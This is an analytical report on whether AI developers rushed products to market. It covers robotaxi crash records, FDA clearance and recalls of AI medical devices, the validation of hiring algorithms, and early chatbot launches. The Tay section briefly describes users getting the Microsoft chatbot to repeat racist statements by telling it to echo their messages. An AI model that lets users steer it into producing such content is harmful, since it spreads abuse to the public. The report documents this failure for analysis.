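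The early crash reports don't settle the matter either. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes eight crashes in the car's first two months of service. But according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of them happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, calculates that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than mileage, though this result depends on the accuracy of the mileage figures.

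Tesla's robotaxis run a version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driver-assistance software in its customers' cars. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into crashes involving FSD in poor visibility, and another a year later into traffic violations such as running red lights. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal records but questioned how much the public can learn from those records, because parts are redacted. Drivers are responsible for supervising FSD in their own cars, so these crashes are weak evidence about the robotaxis.

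### Did slower expansion bring better results?

Waymo took the longest to expand and has the best published record. Cruise grew quickly and closed, while Tesla has driven too few unsupervised miles to compare. This is only weak evidence for patience, because three companies are a small sample and they differ in many ways besides speed. Waymo started years earlier and had the backing of Google's parent company. Its cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras. Cruise's cars also had lidar, so sensors can't explain why it did worse than Waymo. Luck might explain part of the difference, since Cruise's worst crash began with another driver's hit-and-run. Much of the damage to the company came from its failure to tell regulators the full story.

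Cause and effect could also be reversed. A company with a better system has fewer incidents, so regulators have less reason to restrict it and it can expand step by step. A slow launch doesn't always reflect caution either. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised robotaxis for 2020, and the company missed that date by years. Waymo is also no longer slow. It drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, almost a fifth of its total up to then.

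Comparing parts of Waymo's own record avoids some of these problems, because the company and its technology are largely the same throughout. Its results are strongest on city streets, where it has the most driverless experience. The closed-lane incidents happened on freeways, where it had opened its service to the public only a year before. The school-bus reports came from Austin and Atlanta, where it has driven the fewest miles of the five areas in its published data. However, violations are easier to detect in Austin because its school buses carry cameras that record passing cars.

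Waymo had driven on freeways for years before it opened them to passengers, so experience alone evidently wasn't enough. Closed lanes make up a small part of freeway miles, and a specialist behind the wheel may have steered around some of them before the software made the mistake. Millions of supervised miles can therefore leave a company with little evidence about the few situations in which its cars most need help.

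## Reaching the market without tests on patients: medical imaging and surgical AI

A robotaxi company cannot drive enough miles before launch to rule out rare faults. Testing medical AI on new patients is a far smaller task, but many makers don't do it. In the United States, a program that reads mammograms or guides a surgeon's instruments can go on sale without such a test, and this usually breaks no rule. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts about 1,600 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, most through a route called 510(k) clearance.

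### How 510(k) clearance works

The route is named after a section of US law. At least 90 days before selling a device, the maker notifies the FDA and argues that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), a draft guidance document, explains that the two devices must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must raise no new kind of question about safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

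Makers can often show equivalence without clinical data. The draft lists four situations in which the FDA may ask for some: the new device is for a different condition or group of patients, its technology differs from the predicate's, laboratory testing can't settle the question, or a new or greater risk has been found in the predicate. The statute, as FDA quotes it, also lets officials request only the information they need to judge equivalence and requires them to consider the "least burdensome means" of showing it.

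Suppose a company makes a program that flags possible bleeding on head scans, and a rival's cleared program already does the same. The company runs its program on 400 stored scans and shows that it misses no more bleeds than the rival's. The company may then get clearance without installing the program in a hospital. Another company can later cite this program as its predicate, the already cleared device that a new one is compared with. A chain of such comparisons can lead back to a device that nobody tested prospectively, or to one that contained no AI.

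The route makes sense for small changes. If a maker redesigns the screen of a device that hospitals have used for ten years, a new trial would delay the improvement and reveal very little. The reasoning is weaker for a program that learns from data, because it can fail in ways its predicate never did, for example on images from a scanner not represented in its training data.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In radiology, they found trials for three of 1,059 devices. Measuring deaths is a demanding standard for a program that only sorts scans into a queue. The counts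 are also probably too low, because the search relied on trial registration numbers in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any trial a summary left out, but the undercount would have to be very large to overturn the finding that few of these devices have been tested in trials.

### Can a lawful route be a cut corner?

Using 510(k) clearance is not in itself corner-cutting. A developer cuts a corner only when it skips a check it was obliged to do, and US law openly exempts most device makers from prospective testing. If this leads to too little testing, the fault lies mainly with the standard.

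But a company can cut a corner without breaking the law. Suppose the head-scan company had planned a six-month trial at three hospitals, and drops it when a rival applies for clearance and the company's lawyers confirm that the FDA won't ask for one. That company has cut a corner, whereas one that never planned a trial and tested its program thoroughly on varied stored scans has not. The FDA's public summaries don't show this difference, because they describe the tests a maker submitted and not the ones it abandoned. Public records can therefore show how common thin evidence is, but seldom whether haste was the reason.

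Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the incentives favour haste. AI start-ups raise money in short cycles, and their investors value FDA clearance far more than proof that patients benefit. Insurers often pay for a cleared device whether or not such proof exists. A trial therefore delays a start-up by months and earns it little. This account is plausible, but it includes no evidence from inside any company that it dropped a planned trial.

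### What stored images missed in Thai clinics

A prospective test can reveal problems that have little to do with how well a program reads a good image. Google developed a program to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. It had performed about as well as specialists on stored photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues then watched nurses use it in 11 clinics in Thailand (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020).

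In the first six months, nurses put 1,838 images through the program, and it rejected 393 of them (21%) as too poor to grade. Its designers had set a high bar for image quality to avoid wrong answers, but many clinics had no room that nurses could darken enough for good photographs. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, sometimes even though the nurse thought the photograph was readable. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

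None of this would have lowered the program's score on a set of clear stored images. If a program is right about 95% of the images it accepts but rejects 21%, it correctly reads only about 75% of the images that nurses take. Some patients will also never make the extra journey.

The main problems were the lighting and the referrals, not the program itself. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022), a later prospective study at Thai primary-care sites, found that the program caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the specialists who read the same images. Google's team learned about the lighting and the referrals because it observed real clinics while the project was still small. A maker that sold the same program widely based on its laboratory accuracy would have left hospitals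 to discover those problems themselves.

### Haste in an emergency: scans for COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals were short of tests and researchers hurried to build programs that could diagnose the disease from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed the results in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19 using chest radiographs and CT scans*. They found 2,212 papers and preprints from January to early October 2020. Of these, 415 passed an initial screening, and 62 documented their methods well enough for a full review. The reviewers judged none of the models in those 62 papers fit for use with patients.

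Many of the faults came from the data. Some teams combined public collections without noticing that the same images appeared in more than one, so a model could be tested on images it had been trained on. Others took their examples of ordinary pneumonia from a collection of young children's scans, while their COVID-19 patients were adults, so a program could score very well by telling children from adults.

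The pressure came mainly from the emergency, although some researchers also wanted to publish first. An agreement among competitors to slow down would have had little effect on people trying to help overwhelmed hospitals. It is less clear how much the emergency caused the faults, because careless data handling was common in medical imaging research before 2020, and Roberts and colleagues did not compare these papers with slower work from calmer years. Most of the models were also research prototypes, so their faults illustrate rushed validation but do not indicate how many poor products reached patients.

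When developers release a system early and openly justify doing so, users know what testing is missing, but a paper that reports near-perfect accuracy on a flawed test set gives them the impression that none is.

### Two studies of recalls

If weak testing lets faulty devices onto the market, we would expect makers to recall weakly tested devices more often. A recall corrects or withdraws a device already on sale, and for software it may only require an update.

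*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. It sorted the devices by whether their FDA summaries reported a prospective trial, a retrospective test or no validation. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices, in 182 recall events. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices to the end of August 2024 and found that makers had recalled 43 of them. Both studies started from the FDA's list of AI devices, so their samples overlap heavily and the second is not an independent replication of the first.

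| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices recalled | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 43 of 903 (4.8%) |
| Outcome | Whether the maker ever recalled the device | How soon the maker recalled it |
| Weak clinical evidence | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) for no reported validation | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) for missing study information |
| Largest association in the model | Odds ratio 5.9 (2.4 to 14.6) for a publicly traded maker | Hazard ratio 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66) for software combined with hardware |

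An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If makers recall 4% of validated devices, an odds ratio of 2.8 means they recall about 10% of similar devices without validation. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which makers recall devices in two groups. A ratio of 1.39 means that, at any given moment, a device still on the market in one group is 39% more likely to be recalled than a comparable device in the other. The ranges in brackets show the uncertainty.

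Ren and colleagues' range runs from a 16% lower rate to one 3.5 times as high, so it is consistent with no effect. They still describe missing information as a factor that raises the risk, because they counted any factor with at least an 80% probability of a higher rate. That leaves up to a 20% chance that the true effect is zero or in the other direction. They also tested more than 30 variables, so a threshold this low may let through some associations that arose by chance. Their model reduces this risk by pulling weak effects towards zero, but doesn't remove it.

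"Missing" means that Ren and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether a study existed. Devices that definitely had no clinical study are a better test of whether weak evidence leads to recalls, and the paper does not report a raised hazard for them. For a typical radiology device with no known safety problems, it estimates the chance of recall within a year at 3.7% if the device had a study, 4.9% if it had none and 5.4% if the information was missing. These differences are modest, and the ranges around the estimates overlap almost completely.

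In the raw figures, makers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a study and 2.6% of those with one. Much of that gap disappears in the model, which adjusts for other differences between the devices, especially hardware. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone programs. A CT scanner with an AI feature can have a faulty cable or an overheating part, which no test of the AI would have found. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their odds ratio of 2.8 may partly reflect differences in hardware.

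Ren and colleagues, by contrast, may have underestimated the effect of poor testing on recalls, because their model also adjusts for safety problems that users or makers reported after launch. If poor testing leads to such problems, and the problems lead to recalls, adjusting for them hides part of the effect. Together, the studies suggest that devices with weaker evidence face more recalls, but they leave the size of the difference uncertain and don't show that a trial would have prevented the recalls.

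Lee and colleagues also found that 43% of recall events came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Launching too soon could lead to early recalls, but some of the difference arises because many AI devices are new. The study ended in November 2024, so any recall it counted for a device cleared that year had to fall within a year of clearance. The comparison figure comes from devices cleared between 2008 and 2017, which had more time to be recalled later.

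The recorded causes of recalls point to faults that better testing might catch. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) found that makers attributed 68 of 162 AI device recalls (42%) to software design, compared with 7% of recalls for 510(k) devices overall. Makers supply these explanations themselves, and they were still investigating another 23% of the AI recalls.

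### Does investor pressure explain the public companies' record?

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but accounted for 92% of the recall events and almost 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues write that this "may reflect investor-driven pressure for faster launches" and call for further study, but several other explanations fit at least as well.

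Wider use is the most obvious reason a large company might be more likely than a start-up to recall a program. Suppose two programs share a fault that appears once in 200,000 scans. A start-up has sold its program to 10 hospitals that each run 5,000 scans a year, so the fault has about a 22% chance of showing up within a year. A large company has sold its version to 200 such hospitals, which raises the chance to over 99%. The large company is far more likely to have to recall its program, even though the two are equally safe.

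Large companies also have larger product lines. One faulty component can force a maker to recall every device that contains it, and Lee and colleagues counted each recall once for every device it covered. Big public companies may also sell more scanners and other machines, which can develop mechanical faults. They may report problems more thoroughly too, because they have compliance departments and more to lose from hiding a problem. A start-up might send out a software update instead, which the study would count only if the company labelled it a recall.

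One result does seem to support the idea of investor pressure. Validation was lacking for 40% of recalled devices from private companies, compared with 78% of those from established public companies and 97% of those from smaller public ones. MedTech Dive reported this as a lower rate of validation at public companies generally, but the figures cover only recalled devices. Private companies accounted for 15 of the 182 recall events, so their 40% is based on very few cases.

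Private companies have impatient investors too. If Abulibdeh and colleagues are right about start-ups, comparing public and private companies does not separate developers under pressure from those without it. A better study would compare recalls per use, or check whether the same companies spent less time on testing after they sold shares to the public. Without such evidence, the role of investor pressure is only inferred from a bad outcome, which is the weakest grade of evidence.

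### TruDi: what the reports and lawsuits can show

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared the reports that the FDA received before and after the change. In about three years before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, including reports of injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025.

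That is a rise from fewer than three reports a year to about 25. But the count alone can't show that AI was responsible, because nobody has published the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to file reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. Acclarent may have changed other parts of the system at the same time.

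It is also unclear how the AI would have caused the errors. Most of the reports alleged that TruDi misled surgeons about where their instruments were, but Acclarent said the machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and plotted the shortest valid path between two points. A fault in the machine learning could affect instrument tracking, but an investigator would need the system's logs to find out whether it did.

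Two patients who suffered strokes after sinus operations in 2022 and 2023 have sued, and both blame the AI. The same surgeon operated on both. He was a consultant to Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 between 2014 and 2024. One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi as a marketing tool, that the surgeon warned of unresolved problems, and that the company "lowered its safety standards to rush the new technology to market". If true, this would come close to the definition of corner-cutting. The lawsuit also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the technology.

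The reporters could not confirm the warning or examine the supporting material, which a court order keeps confidential. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI.

The 80% figure is hard to judge without knowing what it measured. Labelling 80% of anatomical structures correctly in a planning tool is very different from showing an instrument's position correctly 80% of the time during surgery. If the confidential material includes a test plan with a higher target that managers lowered to meet a launch date, that would be strong evidence of haste. For now, the claim is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the reports to the FDA do little to strengthen it.

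### What the FDA required in 2026

The FDA authorised a record 331 AI devices in 2025, according to MedTech Dive, but still had no general rule that makers must test them prospectively. Its plans for fiscal 2026 still listed its 2023 draft guidance on clinical data as "under construction". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's priorities for the following year include finalising its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their working lives. Even final guidance is usually not binding. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said in April 2026 that makers should validate algorithms in the population that will use them, MedTech Dive reported.

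Generative AI, which produces text or images, was at an earlier stage. In a discussion paper published in August, FDA (2026) asked how to assess devices that use it, both before and after launch. The law firm Katten points out that the paper sets no requirements and is not even draft guidance.

In October 2025, a petition on behalf of the imaging company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology programs from 510(k) review if their makers already had a similar clearance and a plan for monitoring. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, one reason was that the FDA had examined every clearance over several years for one type of diagnostic program and found that reviewers had put all of the applications on hold at some point. In each case this was partly because of problems with the performance tests or their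 results, and many of the makers had earlier clearances. This is good evidence that review catches weak testing even when it doesn't require a trial, but it doesn't show whether the makers had rushed, misunderstood the requirements or lacked the right expertise.

The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice a faulty program. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown when a radiologist reads the scan. After a mammogram, for instance, it may take a biopsy to tell a correct warning from a false one.

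Time pressure can affect regulators as well as companies. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI specialists in one unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and two former employees said the workload had nearly doubled for some device reviewers. The health department said the FDA was applying the same rigorous standards and continuing to recruit. Researchers have also studied this problem in drug reviews, which have deadlines.

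Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective tests or grant clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Tinglong Dai, a co-author, suggested to MedTech Dive that the agency could revoke a clearance after five years if the maker had no public clinical data, no validation after launch and no proof that the device worked in practice. Time-limited clearance would let patients benefit early from a useful device. It would also require the maker to show that the device works in order to keep selling it, whereas now someone has to show that it is failing.

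But a five-year deadline would do little for patients harmed by a faulty device before then. Lee and colleagues estimate that makers recall 8.2% of AI devices within five years of clearance, with about four-fifths of those recalls in the first three. By the fifth year, hospitals might depend on the device, and other makers might have used it as a predicate, which would make the FDA reluctant to withdraw it. A shorter first clearance, limited to a few hospitals until the maker had prospective results, would expose fewer patients.

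## Selling a tool before showing that it works: hiring algorithms

In the United States, a company can sell software for ranking job applicants without a regulator's permission, whereas the maker of a new medical device usually has to satisfy the FDA first. Employers use hiring software to score résumés, questionnaires, games and recorded interviews, and the scores can determine which applications a recruiter reads.

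### What it takes to validate a hiring tool

The main question is whether people with higher scores do the job better. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes three kinds of evidence that US guidelines have accepted since 1978. The scores may predict a measurable result, such as sales. The test may consist of tasks from the job, such as a coding exercise for a programmer. Or it may measure a trait the job requires, such as leadership.

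A vendor can check predictions quickly by testing an employer's current staff, but those employees have already passed the old selection process and may not resemble the applicants. It is better to score new applicants, hide the results from recruiters, and compare the scores a year later with how well the people hired are doing. This still doesn't show how the rejected applicants would have done, and the supervisors who rate performance may be biased.

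Scores should also stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the file format of a résumé. Psychologists measure this with a correlation, which is 1 if both versions put the applicants in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For decisions about individuals, the usual minimum is 0.90, and 0.95 is preferable. Stable scores alone are weak evidence that a tool works, since a program that scored people by the length of their surnames would also be perfectly stable.

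Finally, a tool should not select one group at a much lower rate than another without a good reason. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and a program advances 60 of the men and 20 of the women. The women's rate of 20% is about 67% of the men's rate of 30%, so the program fails the four-fifths test. The employer can still defend the program by showing that it is valid and that the business needs it. An applicant can answer that defence by pointing to another method that would have worked as well with less disparity.

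The rule is only a rough guide, and it is unreliable for small numbers of applicants. If ten men and ten women apply and the program advances five men and three women, the ratio is 0.6, but advancing one more woman would raise it to 0.8.

A program that picked applicants at random would, on average, pass the four-fifths rule while predicting nothing. Raghavan and colleagues point out that the guidelines require employers to validate a selection method only if it has an adverse impact. If a vendor removes the disparity, the guidelines no longer require anyone to show that its product works.

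### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

The best-known failure in this field is a tool that Amazon built for its own use and never sold. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is based on accounts from five unnamed people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and trained 500 models on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models rated applicants from one to five stars. They gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges.

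Amazon noticed the problem by 2015. Engineers made the models neutral to those particular terms, but they couldn't be sure the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

Amazon's résumé-screening tool is mainly evidence of internal testing that worked, though people often cite it as a rushed launch. The engineers found the bias, tried to fix it and failed, and the company gave up the project. Dastin mentions no deadline or competitor, but Amazon was hiring very quickly at the time and had an obvious use for a faster way to read résumés.

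The case is harder to judge because accounts differ on whether recruiters used the tool. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said, in a statement also reported by Meyer (2018) in *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". But Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. If they looked at them before the engineers found the bias, Amazon had given an untested program to people making real decisions, and some women may have missed interviews because of it. The evidence for that is anonymous testimony, and nobody has published figures on how many applicants it could have affected.

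### What vendors told the public

Amazon would have had to work with anyone its tool wrongly recommended, but when a vendor's tool makes that mistake, the employer that bought it has to work with the person. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues searched the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments, including their technical papers and recorded webinars. For 13 vendors, they found no information about validation. Two others said only that they had validated their products, one gave some description of its validation, and one offered a small case study. Only Good&Co published fairly rigorous studies, and those covered its personality test, not the algorithm that used the results to recommend applicants for "culture fit".

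Vendors said more about fairness. Fifteen of the 18 mentioned bias, and all those that made specific claims about removing it aimed for similar selection rates across groups, as we would expect given the legal incentive. But a website isn't a full record of a company's testing, and some vendors may have shown customers validation studies privately.

HireVue was among the vendors with no published validation information. Its software scored recorded interviews partly on applicants' facial movements. A press report quoted in Language Log's *Lombroso and Lavater, reborn as fake AI* said more than 100 employers used the system, which had analysed more than a million job seekers. The campaign group EPIC (2021) had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. These were EPIC's allegations, not findings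 by the agency.

HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced the change the following January, according to *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening* (Maurer, 2021). The company said its language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value".

The words "no longer" imply that facial analysis was once more useful. That may be true, but HireVue had published nothing that outsiders could use to check. If facial analysis never added much, a validation study before the launch could have shown this and spared applicants from having their faces analyzed. An outside audit that HireVue released in 2021 concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but HireVue explains that the auditors examined one assessment for early-career applicants. A finding about fairness also doesn't show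 whether a face predicts job performance.

### The same applicant with a different score

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, tested two products, Crystal and Humantic AI, that infer an applicant's personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. They collected material from 94 graduate students, changed one irrelevant feature at a time, and compared the scores. The table gives the range of correlations between those scores across the personality traits that each product measures.

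| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 or higher |
| LinkedIn profile instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Nothing, but scored again a month later | Identical | 0.96 or higher |

Two students' scores for "steadiness" on Crystal rose from about 30 to about 60 when they submitted a PDF instead of plain text, and two others' fell by about half. Humantic AI scored résumés consistently across file formats, but when a résumé contained a LinkedIn link, it took information from the profile. An applicant could therefore get different personality scores by adding one line of contact details. The two sets of scores in the LinkedIn test were four months apart, but the month-long repeat suggests that the delay explains little of the difference.

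The students all came from technical programmes at one university, and Rhea and colleagues did not examine whether the scores affected anyone's chance of getting a job. Their results still show that the products fell short of the usual standard for decisions about individuals. Both products also used DiSC, a personality test whose publisher says it is "not recommended for pre-employment screening".

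### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The rule, Local Law 144, covers only race and sex. It sets no minimum ratio between groups' results and doesn't require evidence that the tool predicts job performance, so a tool that doesn't work can still comply.

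*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking New York City's audit law, which applies only if the tool replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. They also have a reason to stay silent, since the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a published audit that shows a disparity could help applicants bring a much more expensive lawsuit.

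The published audits are often hard to interpret. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of them and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53%. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Where the audits gave the number missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all those applicants had belonged to the group in question, and 28% if they had the same mix of groups as everyone else. Some auditors used invented applicants with randomly generated scores. Such scores give every group about the same chance, so they provide no information about the tool.

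The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's first two years of enforcement of the law and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

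### *Mobley v. Workday*: vendor or employer?

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, and federal discrimination law has traditionally done the same. But most employers lease their tools and can't inspect the training data or the model. The vendor can inspect both but has less to lose if the tool is unfair. In the simple launch model, bearing a small share of the harm gives the vendor less reason to test.

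A lawsuit against Workday could increase that share. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's recruiting software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him, sometimes within hours. He and the other plaintiffs allege that the software disadvantages Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies this and says it tests its products rigorously. The judge, Rita Lin, rejected claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims that the software has a disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others.

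Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the plaintiffs' newer claims. She ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens people out using signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. She ruled only on which claims can go forward, not on whether the software discriminates.

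The plaintiffs asked in September to proceed as a class action. They cited a Workday witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those people. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

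Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because if a feature cut an applicant's chance of an interview from 8% to 6%, nearly everyone would report rejection with or without it. Only comparing interview rates would reveal the difference, and the data Workday handed over contain no ages. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation.

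### Why rejected applicants can't see the harm

A faulty hiring score is harder to notice than a car crash, which leaves an injured person and a damaged car. An applicant rejected because of a faulty score usually gets a rejection email or no reply, and may not know that a program scored the application.

Even an applicant who knew their score couldn't tell whether bias had caused their rejection. In the four-fifths example, the program rejected 80 of the 100 women. If the women were as well qualified as the men and had advanced at the same 30% rate, it would still have rejected 70, so about one in eight of the rejected women lost out because of the disparity. Finding that pattern requires records of many applicants, which the employer and vendor hold. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a hiring tool is fair or that it works.

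### Did vendors skip validation to save time?

The lack of public validation is well documented, and the evidence doesn't depend on hindsight about a particular disaster. Vendors also had a professional standard to meet, even where the law required little. Under the American Psychological Association's principles for selecting staff, validity is fundamental to a good test, so a vendor that sold an assessment without checking its validity would have skipped a step that established professional practice required.

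There is much less evidence that vendors sold unproven tools because they were in a hurry, let alone because they feared a rival. Nobody appears to have published a document or named testimony showing that a hiring vendor shortened a study to launch first. The reported claims against Workday concern discrimination, not the speed of its testing. On the evidence scale used for the other cases, the idea that competition drove the timing is at best an inference here.

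Other explanations fit at least as well. The law seldom requires validation, and many customers may not ask for it. Data on job performance are hard to get, especially for small companies, and 14 of the 18 vendors in the 2019 study had 50 or fewer employees. Some of the missing checks would barely have delayed a launch. Rhea and colleagues spent about $3,000 on subscriptions for their whole audit. A vendor could save a few hundred résumés in two formats and compare the scores in a day, so if Crystal's makers never did this, a deadline is probably not the reason.

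Time pressure is a more plausible reason for skipping or shortening the study that follows new employees for a year, since a start-up may not have the money to wait that long. To show that a vendor cut this corner, an investigator would need the vendor's original validation plan and a record of who shortened it and why.

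## Letting the public find the faults: chatbot launches

A faulty hiring score can stay hidden for years, but a chatbot's mistakes appear on the user's screen within seconds, and people share the worst ones. A company can therefore learn a lot by releasing a chatbot and watching what happens. But it cuts a corner if, to launch sooner, it skips a test it should have run and leaves the public to find faults the test could have caught.

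A staged release also relies on users to find faults, but the company limits who can take part, monitors the results and decides beforehand what would make it stop. For example, a bank might open a chatbot to 500 customers, have staff read 200 conversations a week, and plan to switch it off if two of them contain dangerous financial advice. If the bank instead opens the chatbot to every customer, with a feedback button and a warning that answers may be wrong, it is leaving the testing to its customers, even if it calls the launch an "experiment" or a "preview".

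### Tay, 2016

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016 to imitate how 18- to 24-year-olds write online. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft built it from public data and material by staff who included improvisational comedians. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes how users got Tay to repeat racist statements within hours, after which it began to produce its own. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times (Wikipedia, *Tay (chatbot)*), which is over one tweet a second and far too many for staff to read.

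Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised two days after the launch. He wrote that his team had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay, but had overlooked this particular attack.

The coordination among users explains the scale of the abuse more than it explains why Tay was vulnerable. Many of the worst tweets came from users telling Tay to repeat what they wrote, which one hostile tester could have tried in an afternoon. But there is no known evidence that Microsoft dropped a planned test or was rushing to meet a deadline. Microsoft seems to have designed its testing poorly and then released Tay without limits, which was careless but doesn't meet the definition of corner-cutting.

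### Bard and Google's "code red"

The evidence of pressure is much better for the chatbots that followed ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Google had done much of the research behind such systems but had not released one to consumers. In December its leaders declared a "code red". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing possible harms.

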